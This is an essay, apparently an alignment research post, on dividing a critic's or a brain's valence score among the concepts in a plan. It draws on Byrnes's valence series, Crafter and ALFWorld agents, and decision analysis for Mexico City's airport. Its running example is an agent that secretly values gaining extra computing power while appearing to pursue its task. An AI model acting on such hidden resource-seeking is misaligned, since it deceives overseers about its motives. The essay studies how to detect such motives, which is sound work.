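# Attributing the valence of a compound thought to its component concepts

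## One value score for a plan made of many concepts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, using a numerical signal called the reward. Many such agents also learn an evaluator that gives a whole situation or plan a single score for how good it is, and some researchers think that brains do something similar. Attribution means trying to divide that score among the ideas the plan contains. For example, if an agent gives a high score to a plan that finishes a task, pleases the person overseeing it and gains extra computing power, attribution means trying to work out how much of the score is due to the computing power.

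Two agents can choose that plan for different reasons. One agent's evaluator might give 12 points for finishing the task and nothing for anything else, while the other's gives 12 points for the computing power alone. Both agents score the plan at 12 and carry it out, so an overseer who watches them sees no difference. If each agent is then offered a plan that finishes the task with the computers it already has, the first agent scores it at 12 and the second at 0. An overseer would rather learn this by examining the evaluator than wait until such a choice comes up.

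### How an agent scores a plan

Reward comes from the training set-up. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft, an agent receives 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. Most steps bring nothing. An agent that had to wait for reward before it could judge its position would learn slowly, so it also learns a critic, or value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied the critic of a Crafter agent. In slightly simplified notation, the quantity that such a critic estimates for a state s is

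V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards, E is the average over what might happen if the agent goes on acting as it does now, and γ is a number (0.99 in their agent) that makes later rewards count for less. The critic's output is a learned guess about reward, and it can be wrong.

An agent that plans also needs a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines this as any approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and an action. A concept is a learned unit of the world model, such as "gains computing resources", that a given thought either contains or lacks. This is crude, since an agent can gain a little computing power or a lot, but *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such binary concepts standard and defines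 a concept as a function that returns 1 for states where it holds and 0 elsewhere.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, combined these parts in a language-model agent that does household chores in a text game, ALFWorld. At each step the policy, the part of the agent that produces actions, proposed four candidates. The world model predicted what the game would print after each one, the critic scored each prediction, and the agent carried out the candidate with the highest score. The only reward was 1 for a completed chore, so the critic's score estimated the probability of success. The agent completed 66.4% of the chores this way, against 56.9% when it took a majority vote among its four candidates.

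The same critic was unreliable on most individual pairs. Among 195 pairs of candidates with different estimated chances of success, it put 57% in the right order, and the median gap between its scores for the two candidates was 0.008. Part of this low accuracy comes from the estimates themselves, which Gao and colleagues based on only three continuations per candidate. The critic correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one candidate succeeded all three times and the other never did. Still, dividing a gap of 0.008 among several concepts will mostly produce noise.

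Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain runs a loop of roughly this kind. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* he uses "valence" for a brain signal that evaluates whatever thought is currently active. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and may turn into action; if it is negative, the brain discards the thought and looks for another. Valence combines reward with the critic's forecast. Innate circuits make it negative in response to pain, while the idea of walking to the shop can have positive valence only because the walk leads to candy. A sympathetic account in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

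Byrnes attaches valence to a thought, and the same action can be part of many thoughts. Going to the gym may appeal to someone when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution and repel them when they think of the noise and the smell. So whether or not the neuroscience holds up, the score to divide is that of a particular thought with its particular contents.

### A critic with three concepts

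Suppose a critic scores plans by three on/off concepts: T (the plan finishes the task), O (it pleases the overseer) and R (it gains resources). These concepts allow eight possible plans.

| Concepts in the plan | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| T | 4 |
| O | 2 |
| R | 0 |
| T and O | 6 |
| T and R | 10 |
| O and R | 2 |
| T, O and R | 12 |

The formula 4T + 2O + 6TR reproduces the whole table, where each letter is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if absent. The product TR is 1 only when both T and R are present, so this critic adds 6 points for resources if the plan also finishes the task, and none otherwise. Those 6 points are an interaction, a part of the score that depends on two concepts occurring together.

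One way to decide how much of the full plan's 12 points to credit to each concept is to remove that concept and see how far the score drops. Another is to add only that concept to the empty plan and see how far the score rises.

| Method | T | O | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the full plan | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Add to the empty plan | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Neither row sums to the plan's score of 12, though the arithmetic in both is correct. Removing either T or R eliminates the 6-point interaction, so removal attributes it to both. Adding a single concept to an empty plan never produces the interaction, so addition attributes it to neither. More generally, removal counts an interaction among k concepts k times, and addition doesn't count it at all. An overseer wants to know whether this critic assigns any value to resources, and removal gives 6 while addition gives 0.

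If the score were a sum of one term per concept, the two methods would agree and their shares would add up to the total. So it matters whether Byrnes is right to propose, in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, that a thought's valence is roughly the sum of its parts.

Researchers use both tests. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 ways of explaining a machine-learning model by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the measurements. Six of the methods in its table remove one feature at a time from the full set. One fits a separate model to each single feature, which corresponds to adding a concept to an empty plan. The most common summary is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. Researchers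 have also applied it to agents' value functions in small games.

Epidemiologists know the overshoot well. The 2017 Global Burden of Disease study estimated the share of oesophageal cancer deaths attributable to each of five risk factors: smoking 39.1%, alcohol 31.8%, high body mass index 18.6%, a diet low in fruit 19.0% and chewing tobacco 7.3%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that these add up to 115.8% and leave no room for any other cause. The paper's solution, which rests on six assumptions, is to list the interactions separately. Smoking by itself then accounts for 16.3% of deaths, the five factors acting separately for 41.9%, their interactions for about 33%, and everything else for 25.4%. The same method applied to the full plan gives 4 to T, 2 to O and 6 to the pair T-and-R. These add up to 12, but the method still doesn't give a figure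 for resources alone.

### Interactions in a trained critic

The 6TR term would matter little if trained critics were additive in practice. Naderi and colleagues looked for dependencies between elements of a game state in their Crafter agent by changing one element, keeping the rest fixed and recording the critic's new score. An agent in Crafter can mine a diamond only if it holds an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond and scored four versions of each, with the diamond and the pickaxe each present or absent. The version with both scored higher than the other three in 95.61% of cases.

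This looks like T and R again, but the test is weaker than it seems, because an additive critic that gave some points for a diamond and some for a pickaxe would always pass it. Their test with water is better evidence. They measured how much the sight of water raised the score, and checked whether the rise was positive and larger when the agent was both unhealthy and parched (health 2 out of 9, internal water 0) than when health, internal water or both were at 9. An additive critic would give the same rise in all four conditions. In 82.25% of 9,473 states, the rise was largest in the unhealthy and parched condition, and the figure for food was 83.24%. So at least one trained critic has sizeable interactions, and they are sensible.

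### What "absent" means

Naderi and colleagues removed the diamond by replacing every visible diamond with stone. They note that stone is not a completely neutral substitute, since the agent can mine it too. Every attribution method has some version of this difficulty, because a contribution is always a difference from a baseline, the reference thought with concepts absent or set to an average value.

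The choice can change the answer a great deal. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on Shapley values, reviews three popular ways to remove a feature: replace it with a fixed reference value, average the score over the feature's values according to how common they are overall, or average it according to how common they are given the remaining features. In the full plan, replacing R with the reference value "no resources gained" lowers the score from 12 to 6, so R gets 6 points. If half of all plans gain resources, the overall average is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, so R gets 3. If 90% of the plans that finish the task and please the overseer also gain resources, the average given T and O is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4, so R gets 0.6.

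Even the formula depends on the baseline. If we replace R with its opposite, L, for "makes do with the resources it has", which is 1 exactly when R is 0, the formula becomes 10T + 2O − 6TL. Every plan keeps its old score, but finishing the task now seems to be worth 10 points instead of 4, and the bonus for resources has become a penalty for going without them. The critic provides no basis for choosing between the two versions, so an investigator has to decide which situation counts as normal and should state that choice when reporting a number.

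### What the critic computes, why, and what the agent would do

Suppose someone reports that resources account for 6 of the plan's 12 points. The claim could be about what the critic computes, about why it came to compute that, or about what the agent would do if the plan no longer gained resources. Evidence on one of these can leave the other two unresolved.

The eight scores fully describe what the three-concept critic computes. Removing and adding concepts give different answers because they summarise those scores differently. Such scores are harder to get from a trained critic, though Crafter makes this easier because the investigator can edit a short list of labelled objects. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects the world model of a brain-like AI to have millions of unlabelled entries, some as hard to put into words as a charismatic salesperson's instincts,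 and all liable to change while the system runs. In a system like that, finding R may be harder than scoring it.

Knowing the function exactly would not explain its origin. The trainers may have rewarded only finished tasks, and an agent that finished one task with extra resources may have gone on to finish more, so that T and R together predicted more reward. Or they may have given a bonus for resources held at the end of a finished task. Either history could produce 4T + 2O + 6TR, and removing and adding concepts would not distinguish the two. That requires examining the reward and the course of training. In Crafter, swapping in the inventory from late in an episode lowered the critic's score for both the early and the late scene in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes. Naderi and colleagues explain this by the reward rule: each achievement is rewarded only once, so a full inventory is a sign that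 little reward remains. This seems a better explanation than the one the scores alone suggest, that tools and materials are bad to own.

The agent's behavior depends on its alternatives as well as on the score. Removing R from the full plan lowers the score from 12 to 6. An agent that keeps any plan scoring above zero would continue with the plan after this drop, but the same 6-point drop would make an agent with a rival plan worth 8 switch to the rival.

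Some agents act without using their critic. The final method of Gao and colleagues uses the world model and the critic only during training, and afterwards the policy acts alone. It completes 87.5% of the ALFWorld chores, compared with 63.5% for the standard training method they started from. Altering a concept in the critic's input while this agent is acting would not change its behaviour. The Crafter agent's critic likewise shaped the policy during training, and its scores track the agent's behaviour only loosely. The agent ended its own game by walking into lava in 69.0% of the evaluation episodes. Just before that step, the critic's score was negative in 71.84% of cases and zero or higher in the other 28.16%.

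## Byrnes's proposal that a thought's valence is roughly the sum of its parts

Byrnes splits the brain's handling of a thought into three jobs. A thought generator, mainly in the cortex, holds the world model and produces the thoughts. It learns by predicting upcoming sensory input. Thought assessors, which also learn, translate the concepts in a thought into quantities, such as expected pain, that older control circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can use. Those circuits contain the innate drives, such as the one that makes pain bad. The genome probably specifies hundreds of these drives.

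One thought assessor estimates valence, and Byrnes calls its output the valence guess. The assessor learns from the actual valence of earlier thoughts. The brain often uses the guess as the actual valence of the current thought, but an innate drive can override it. For example, someone may expect little from a dish, but if they are hungry and the food turns out to be good, a drive makes the actual valence positive, and the assessor raises its guess for next time.

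The valence guess thus acts as the brain's critic, in the reinforcement learning sense, and the innate drives supply its reward. The match is loose because a guess that no drive overrides becomes the actual valence, so the assessor then learns from its own guess. Byrnes calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Adding and averaging

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes treats a thought as an assembly of small interlocking pieces and proposes, as a simple model, that its valence is a weighted sum of their valences. When someone imagines a teddy bear on their bed, the thought's valence draws on the valences their brain assigns to that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things. The weights depend on what the person is paying attention to.

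This rule gives a valence even to concepts that hardly ever make up a whole thought. Few people can think of the moon and nothing else, but "the moon" can still have a valence that raises or lowers the valence of thoughts such as "someday I'll visit the moon". The rule also explains how a plan that nobody has tried can be appealing. If someone likes the idea of a sandwich for dinner, they will probably also like the idea of walking to a particular café and eating a sandwich there, because the second thought contains most of the first. A brain has to evaluate plans it has never encountered, and it can do so with little computation by adding up the valences of familiar parts.

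Byrnes describes the rule as "linearly additive" and then, in the teddy bear example, as "some kind of weighted average". These are different rules. Take a thought with two pieces worth 6 and 2, and add a third piece worth 1, all with equal weight. The sum rises from 8 to 9, while the average falls from 4 to 3. In general, if a thought has total weight W and average A, adding a piece with weight w and value v changes the average by

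w(v − A) / (W + w)

so a piece helps only if it is better than what is already there. Its contribution depends on its company, and the two tests from the three-concept critic disagree again. Removing the 6 from the three-piece thought lowers the average from 3 to 1.5, which credits it with 1.5 points, but a thought containing nothing else would score 6.

People may well both add and average. Byrnes gives the example of a prize-winner who can choose (A) five lovely plates, (B) five lovely plates and ten ugly ones, or (C) five passable plates. He suggests that some people would choose B over A because it has more plates, C over B because its average quality is higher, and A over C. He knows of no experiment with exactly these options. If he is right, the same person adds or averages depending on what the comparison brings to mind. Experiments with foods and bundles of goods provide better evidence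 on this.

The weights leave a bigger loophole, because a "linear" rule can fit almost anything if attention to one concept can vary freely with the rest of the thought. In the three-concept critic, T could have a valence of 4, O a valence of 2 and R a valence of 6. The weight on R could be 1 when the plan finishes the task and 0 otherwise, as if resources came to mind only when there was a task to use them on. The weighted sum would then reproduce all eight scores, including the interaction. The claim has content only if something other than the scores fixes the weights, such as a separate measurement of attention.

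### Thoughts that reverse a concept's sign

Byrnes himself points out an obvious problem with a linear rule. Thinking "I will fight against Hamas" requires activating the concept of Hamas. The more a pro-Israel reader dislikes Hamas, the more they will like the idea of fighting it, but under a linear rule, that dislike would make the thought less appealing. Byrnes wrote the example for pro-Israel readers and invites others to swap the names. "X is false", "I'm opposed to X" and "X is about to end" cause the same problem, so there is no shortage of counterexamples.

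Choosing better numbers doesn't help. Suppose a person dislikes X, with a valence of −5, and likes Y, with a valence of +5, and let e be the valence of "is about to end". Adding gives e − 5 for "X is about to end" and e + 5 for "Y is about to end". The second thought scores 10 points higher whatever e is, and it still scores higher if we average with fixed weights, but almost everyone would rank the first thought higher.

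One of Byrnes's answers is that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept that can have a positive valence even though "Hamas" alone has a negative one. In June 2026 he rewrote the rest of his reply, narrowing the claim of linearity to the valence guess. The actual valence is linear only while the brain defers to that guess. When an innate drive overrides it, "all bets are off" and one has to study that particular drive. He thinks overrides by social drives explain how he can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat.

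The thought "I'm gonna avoid traffic" involves no enemy, so Byrnes treats it separately. A person who thinks this is probably picturing clear roads, which are pleasant, and hardly picturing the traffic. In other cases, the person might alternate between imagining the bad thing, which brings anxiety, and noticing that it doesn't apply, which brings relief. The relief probably involves innate drives too. Byrnes says he isn't entirely sure of the details.

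The point about clear roads is a good one, because a word can appear in a sentence without the matching concept being very active in the thought. Counterexamples made of sentences are therefore weaker than they seem. The override reply has a gap. The assessor learns from actual valence, so after a person has enjoyed several enemies' defeats, their assessor should start to predict the enjoyment. If its only inputs are "my enemy" and "is about to end", it can raise its prediction for the enemy's end only by raising the valence of one of them. Raising the valence of "my enemy" also makes the enemy's success more appealing, and raising that of "is about to end" makes the end of things the person loves more appealing. So either the drive would have to correct the guess every time, or the assessor must have some further concept to use.

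In 2023, Byrnes explained a similar case differently. He suggested that imagining a supervillain blowing up the moon is a thought in two steps, with the moon first present and then absent, and that the brain responds to the change. If something with a valence of 5 disappears, the change is −5, and if its valence is −5, the change is +5. This gives the right sign for thoughts about something ending, without any social drive. It's less clear how it would apply to "I'm opposed to X", where nothing disappears.

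Byrnes says he feels strongly that the valence guess is linear, for neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons, but he doesn't spell them out. When a reader challenged him, he replied that he had deliberately left out the justification, because he would rather wait for someone else to publish a correct account of concepts in the cortex than help produce one sooner. He added that the rest of the series barely relies on the claim, and that a weaker version, in which valence is approximately linear in certain circumstances, would probably be enough. For now, readers have to judge the claim mostly by how well it fits examples.

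### Whether composite concepts rescue the claim

The same reader complained that Byrnes had answered a counterexample by constructing new concepts that fit the linear model better, and had given little reason to expect that suitable concepts would always exist. Another commenter saw no reason to assume linearity. The brain might learn a function that gives "I will fight against X" the opposite valence to X. Or it might never compute a valence for X by itself, and just tend to learn that fighting X becomes more attractive as liking X becomes less attractive.

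The first complaint can be made precise with the critic 4T + 2O + 6TR, which becomes additive once "finishes the task and gains resources" counts as a concept worth 6 points. With n on/off concepts, there are 2ⁿ possible thoughts and 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of one or more concepts. If every combination can be a concept with its own valence, a sum can match any set of scores once the empty thought is set to zero. With 20 concepts, there are 1,048,575 adjustable numbers. Linearity would then be true of every possible brain, so we would learn nothing about ours from it.

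Byrnes's model contains a restriction that could prevent this. The thought generator learns its concepts by predicting sensory input, so "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" should be a unit only if it helps with that prediction. The valence assessor can use only the units it receives. Neuroscientists can't yet identify a person's units without looking at valence. If they could, they could test whether the valence guess is linear in those units.

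New dislikes are harder to explain under this proposal. Someone who began disliking a football team ten minutes ago will be pleased to hear that it has lost, but they have had no time to learn a separate unit for that team's defeats. They could have a general unit, "something I dislike failing", with a positive valence from long experience. But the thought generator can activate this unit only if it has already registered that the person dislikes the team.

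Byrnes's model allows for that. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, a copy of the valence signal goes back to the thought generator as one more sensory input, so a person can imagine feeling a valence much as they imagine seeing a tree. The imagined valence is then part of the thought and can affect the thought's real valence. On this account, the sign flips inside the thought generator, and the assessor only adds up the results. Many artificial neural networks similarly apply a weighted sum after several nonlinear steps, and this final sum doesn't make the network's output additive in its original inputs.

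Composite concepts can preserve the linear rule, but they make it much less useful for attribution. Suppose the thought "I will fight against X" has three pieces: taking action (+1), X (−5) and fighting something I dislike (+9). The total is 5. If we replace X with nothing in particular, the composite also disappears and the total falls to 1. Measured by removal, X contributes +4 to the thought even though its own valence is −5, so using that valence alone would give the wrong sign for its effect.

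### A concept's valence as a rule of thumb

Byrnes thinks people misunderstand what it means for even a single concept to have a valence. A positive valence is a snap judgement that a plan is worth carrying out or that an imagined future is worth bringing about. "Israel" and "the moon" are neither plans nor futures, so a valence attached to them isn't a judgement about anything in particular. Byrnes borrows the point from a 2014 blog post in which Scott Alexander asks whether readers are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. Most people can answer, though the question is not about any specific fact, moral principle or policy.

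Byrnes treats the valence of a concept such as "Israel" as a learned heuristic that the more a plan involves Israel, the more likely a person is to want to carry it out. He thinks the brain needs heuristics to assess unfamiliar plans, but that broad ones are unreliable. For example, "religion" covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket he once bought in a Vatican gift shop, and a single strong valence is unlikely to suit both.

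Byrnes also has a friend with whom he tends to agree about specific economic policies, though "capitalism" has a positive valence for him and a negative one for the friend. They disagree about what counts as capitalism, which mostly cancels the difference. In the extreme case, the friend would apply the word to exactly the policies that Byrnes doesn't. If Byrnes then gave capitalism +3 and the friend gave it −3, they would rank every policy in the same order, all else equal. We can't infer much about someone's choices from a concept's valence unless we also know which thoughts activate the concept.

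It also does not show where the valence came from, because things that people think of together tend to acquire similar valences. Byrnes's gym-goer, for example, may keep switching between thoughts of the New Year's resolution and the noise. When one thought regularly leads to another, learning pulls the valence of the first towards that of the second. If the resolution starts at 6 and the noise at −4 (invented figures), and each switch closes a tenth of the gap, then one switch from the resolution to the noise lowers the resolution to 5, and a switch back raises the noise to −3.1. The resolution is now less motivating and the noise less off-putting, although the gym is just as loud.

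An AI that learned this way could develop a positive valence for extra computing power just because thoughts of it often led to thoughts of finished tasks. That valence would then affect later plans, including plans that involve no task.

### Setting the valence of "human flourishing"

If a concept's valence is a number stored inside a system, an engineer could change it. In 2023 Byrnes proposed doing this to a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI that would match general human intelligence using learning algorithms similar to the brain's. He called it a plan for mediocre alignment, where alignment means giving an AI the motivations its makers intend. He had no strong reason to think the plan would succeed or fail.

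The plan starts with an AI that has learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language. The engineers find the pattern of activity for the concept, for instance by recording which units respond when someone in a video says the words. They then set the concept's valence extremely high, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero. After that, the AI judges plans by how strongly they activate "human flourishing". Byrnes compares the AI to a person who becomes a devoted moon fan after their greatest hero tells them the moon is awesome.

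The edit relies on additivity. Engineers change one number and expect the change to raise the score of every plan that serves human flourishing, including plans the AI has yet to think of. In Byrnes's example, the thought of recharging a battery might have zero valence, but "recharge my battery and so increase human flourishing" should appeal to the AI because it contains the valuable concept. "Put an end to human flourishing" also contains that concept, so under a purely additive rule the edit would raise the score of both plans.

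According to the June 2026 rewrite, innate drives handle many such reversals in humans. The 2023 plan makes a single change to the AI's desires and doesn't include human social drives. The AI might still dislike the end of flourishing, either through the two steps Byrnes describes for the exploding moon or through a composite concept. But setting everything else to zero would also erase the valence of any composite the AI already had. Whoever made the edit would need to know how the AI represents "put an end to" as well as "human flourishing".

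It also matters whether the AI adds or averages the valences of a thought's parts. Suppose human flourishing has a valence of 100 and everything else has a valence of zero. A detailed plan with 20 equally weighted parts, one of which is human flourishing, scores 100 if the AI adds and 5 if it averages. A daydream only about flourishing scores 100 either way, so an AI that averages would prefer the daydream to the plan.

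Byrnes doubts that a real agent could function if every concept except human flourishing had zero valence. It would probably need to like useful habits directly, such as keeping a to-do list, so that it didn't have to trace each one back to human flourishing. He suggests letting the old valences fade while normal learning gives new ones to whatever proves useful. But the AI might then reflect on its life and decide to pursue those useful things at the expense of flourishing. He hopes that human flourishing would keep the highest valence, since a means seems to acquire less valence than the end it serves, but he admits that this could fail.

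The second assumption is that the engineers have found the right concept. Units that respond when someone says "human flourishing" might represent human flourishing, a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes would check when else the units are active and what they connect to. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he warns that a developer who keeps pausing an AI to re-examine its concepts may lose to a less careful competitor who runs theirs at full speed.

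He also thinks the target has to be a single unit of the world model. A reader suggested replacing human flourishing with an instruction to increase the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes liked the aim but considered it a complicated, multi-step thought with no single place to attach a valence. He repeats the restriction in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), saying that the goals he has some idea how to install have to be "kinda atomic concepts", or else concrete, tied to an immediate check, or related to people's feelings.

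Even the right concept may stop being right as the AI learns more or considers stranger plans. "Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and they may no longer all apply to the same things. For example, an AI devoted to human flourishing might try to stop people from turning themselves into something slightly different from humans. The designers' plan gives them no control over how the AI would settle such cases.

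This worry has grown. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes writes that the plan seems to clash with continuous learning and with changes in the AI's circumstances and concepts. He is also unnerved by a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. In the 2026 notes he is "much more pessimistic" about this approach than about the main alternative, giving an AI something like human social drives. But in the June 2026 rewrite he still calls the linearity claim basically right.

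The 2026 notes describe the underlying difficulty as a dilemma. If feedback keeps updating what an AI finds good or bad, the AI will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the feedback no longer tracks what its designers meant. If the updates stop, the AI's concepts will keep changing, and the valences it has already learned will no longer mean what they did. A one-off edit to "human flourishing" has the second problem. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but if he has to choose, he now mostly favours continuing the updates, as happens in people.

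## Siting Mexico City's airport and the conditions for splitting a utility function

Byrnes leaves readers to judge additivity by how well it fits examples. Decision analysts, who help people with conflicting aims choose between options, have worked on tests for it since the 1960s. They ask someone about trade-offs and gambles, and the answers show whether a sum can represent that person's preferences.

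In the summer of 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works used such tests to plan the capital's airports for the rest of the century. The existing airport at Texcoco was close to the city, and the main alternative was farmland at Zumpango, about 25 miles out. The ministry hired Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and Richard de Neufville as consultants. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) puts the consultants' total time at 50 man-days.

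Under each plan, each of four classes of aircraft (international, domestic, general and military) would use one of the two sites, and these assignments could change in 1975, 1985 and 1995. That allows 16 arrangements at each date and 16³ = 4,096 plans, too many for an official to compare by intuition. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) lists the six attributes the team used to judge the plans: cost, capacity, access time, safety, social disruption and noise. The team measured social disruption, for example, by the number of people an airport would displace.

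The consultants then built a utility function for Mexico's Director of Airports. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Plans with uncertain outcomes can then be ranked by their average utility, weighted by probability. The function serves the same purpose as a critic's score, but the consultants built it from a person's answers.

### The questions

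Suppose an analyst asks how many extra minutes of travel the Director would accept to spare 100,000 people from aircraft noise. The analyst asks first with cost, capacity, safety and displacement all at good levels, then with all four at poor levels. If the Director's answer to every such trade-off question is the same at all levels of the other four attributes, access time and noise are preferentially independent of those four. In general, a group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if preferences over the group don't depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed.

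The analyst also asks which guaranteed access time would be as good as a 50–50 gamble between the shortest and the longest, then repeats the question with the other attributes changed. If preferences over all gambles over access time stay the same, access time is utility independent of the other attributes.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a theorem that keeps the interview short. With three or more attributes, the analyst chooses one, say access time. If access time paired with each other attribute is preferentially independent of the rest, and access time itself is utility independent, the whole utility function is either a sum or a particular kind of product. For six attributes, the analyst checks five pairs and one set of gambles. The analyst never has to ask about a trade-off among more than two attributes, or a gamble in which more than one varies.

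After that, the analyst needs a scaling constant and a curve for each attribute, with the curve running from 0 at the worst level considered to 1 at the best. The constant for cost is the utility of a plan with the best cost and the worst level of everything else. To find it, the analyst can ask what probability of winning would make a gamble between the best of everything and the worst of everything just as attractive as that plan.

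### When a ranking can be a sum

Preferential independence concerns only how a person ranks outcomes they are sure to get. Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that this ranking is additive, meaning that some sum of one term per attribute reproduces it, if at least three attributes matter, every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, and preferences vary continuously over a full range of combinations.

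Six attributes have 62 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the full set. In 1968, W. M. Gorman proved that if two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent, so are their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap. Checking five pairs that all share one attribute is therefore enough.

The sum is also nearly unique. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) explains that two sums representing the same ranking can differ only in their unit and in a constant added to each term. Once an investigator has chosen a baseline, the ranking alone fixes each attribute's share of the total rise above it. This is ideal for attribution because it requires no convention about the order in which to add or remove attributes.

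With only two attributes, independence is too weak to guarantee an additive ranking. Any score that rises with both *a* and *b* satisfies it, however it combines them. One example is the score a + b + ab², with plans written as (a, b). The plans (3, 0) and (1, 1) tie at 3, and (1, 2) and (7, 0) tie at 7. If the ranking were additive, we could write each tie as an equation between sums, add the equations and cancel the terms that appear on both sides. The result would be a tie between (3, 2) and (7, 1), but they score 17 and 15, so no sum of a value for *a* and a value for *b* can give this ranking.

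A two-attribute ranking must satisfy the Thomsen condition, which requires such ties to carry over, as well as independence. A third attribute makes the Thomsen condition unnecessary because an analyst can compare steps in noise and steps in cost with the same step in access time, and preferential independence keeps those comparisons stable.

The theorems also assume that attributes have many levels, so that a small change in one can exactly offset a change in another. On/off concepts don't allow this. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg constructed a ranking of the 32 combinations of five on/off items that passes every independence test but can't be produced by adding up values for the items. A critic that scores plans by whether they contain each of five concepts could have such a ranking, so passing the tests would be evidence of additivity but not proof.

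### Gambles need a stronger condition

An additive ranking doesn't guarantee an additive utility function. In one study that Keeney surveys, J. G. Roche asked nine people in a small school district how they would trade off results in English, science, mathematics and social studies. Every pair of subjects was preferentially independent, so he could build an additive function that ranked sets of results. Keeney warns that such a function may not be suitable for choosing between budgets whose results are uncertain.

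Peter Fishburn's work in the 1960s supplied the missing condition, now called additive independence. A person's preferences among gambles must depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. For example, one gamble might offer equal chances of good cost with good capacity and bad cost with bad capacity, while another offers equal chances of good cost with bad capacity and bad cost with good capacity. Both give good cost half the time and good capacity half the time, so a person with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. But many people would reject the first because both attributes might turn out badly.

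If the conditions in Keeney's theorem hold but additive independence doesn't, utility takes the multiplicative form

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)…(1 + kkₙuₙ)

where uᵢ is the score from 0 to 1 on attribute i, kᵢ is its scaling constant, and k is one further number that controls all the interactions. Setting every uᵢ to 1 must give U = 1, and this fixes k. If the scaling constants add up to 1, the utility is simply their weighted sum. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive and good levels reinforce each other; if they add up to more than 1, k is between −1 and 0 and good levels partly substitute for each other.

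For example, suppose there are two attributes with k₁ = k₂ = 0.3. Then 1 + k = (1 + 0.3k)², which expands to 1 + k = 1 + 0.6k + 0.09k². Removing the solution k = 0 leaves k = 0.4/0.09, or about 4.44, and multiplying out the formula gives

U = 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂

Either good attribute alone has a utility of 0.3, and both together have a utility of 1. The largest term, the remaining 0.4, comes from having both and can't be assigned to either one. A person with this utility function would prefer a 50-50 gamble between both good attributes and neither, worth 0.5 on average, to the certainty of exactly one, worth 0.3.

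The Director's answers did not fit an additive utility function. His scaling constants were 0.48 for cost, 0.60 for capacity, 0.10 for access time, 0.35 for safety, and 0.18 each for displacement and noise. They add up to 1.89, which gives k ≈ −0.877. With the other four attributes at their worst, an even chance of getting both good cost and good capacity or neither is worth 0.41, while an even chance of getting one or the other is worth 0.54.

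The ministry had favoured moving all flights to Zumpango early. After a second model that included political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course, the ministry recommended developing Zumpango in stages. Keeney says the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations to the President, though he is unsure how much it influenced the final decision.

### What the Director's function does to attribution

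The constants let us repeat the two tests from the three-concept critic. The second column below shows the effect of improving one attribute when all of them start at their worst level. The third shows the effect of making one attribute as bad as possible when all of them start at their best. The last column comes from taking logarithms.

| Attribute | Rise from all-worst | Drop from all-best | Share after taking logs |
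|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.48 | 0.10 | 26.1% |
| Capacity | 0.60 | 0.16 | 35.6% |
| Access time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.4% |
| Safety | 0.35 | 0.06 | 17.5% |
| People displaced | 0.18 | 0.03 | 8.2% |
| Noise | 0.18 | 0.03 | 8.2% |
| Sum | 1.89 | 0.39 | 100% |

The difference between the worst and best plans is 1. Removal undershoots this total and addition overshoots it, because the airport's attributes substitute for each other. The three-concept critic showed the opposite pattern. A bad cost matters much less in an otherwise excellent plan than in an otherwise terrible one, so an investigator who only removed concepts from good plans would conclude that nothing mattered much to the Director.

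The columns agree on the order of the attributes, with capacity first and access time last, so for this function the order is more reliable than the amounts. But all the figures depend on the range of levels that the analysts considered. If they had allowed for a much longer journey to the airport, access time would have received a larger constant even though the Director's tastes were the same.

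### Interactions that depend on the scale

The last column works because logarithms turn products into sums. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the multiplicative form gives

log(1 + kU) = log(1 + kk₁u₁) + … + log(1 + kkₙuₙ)

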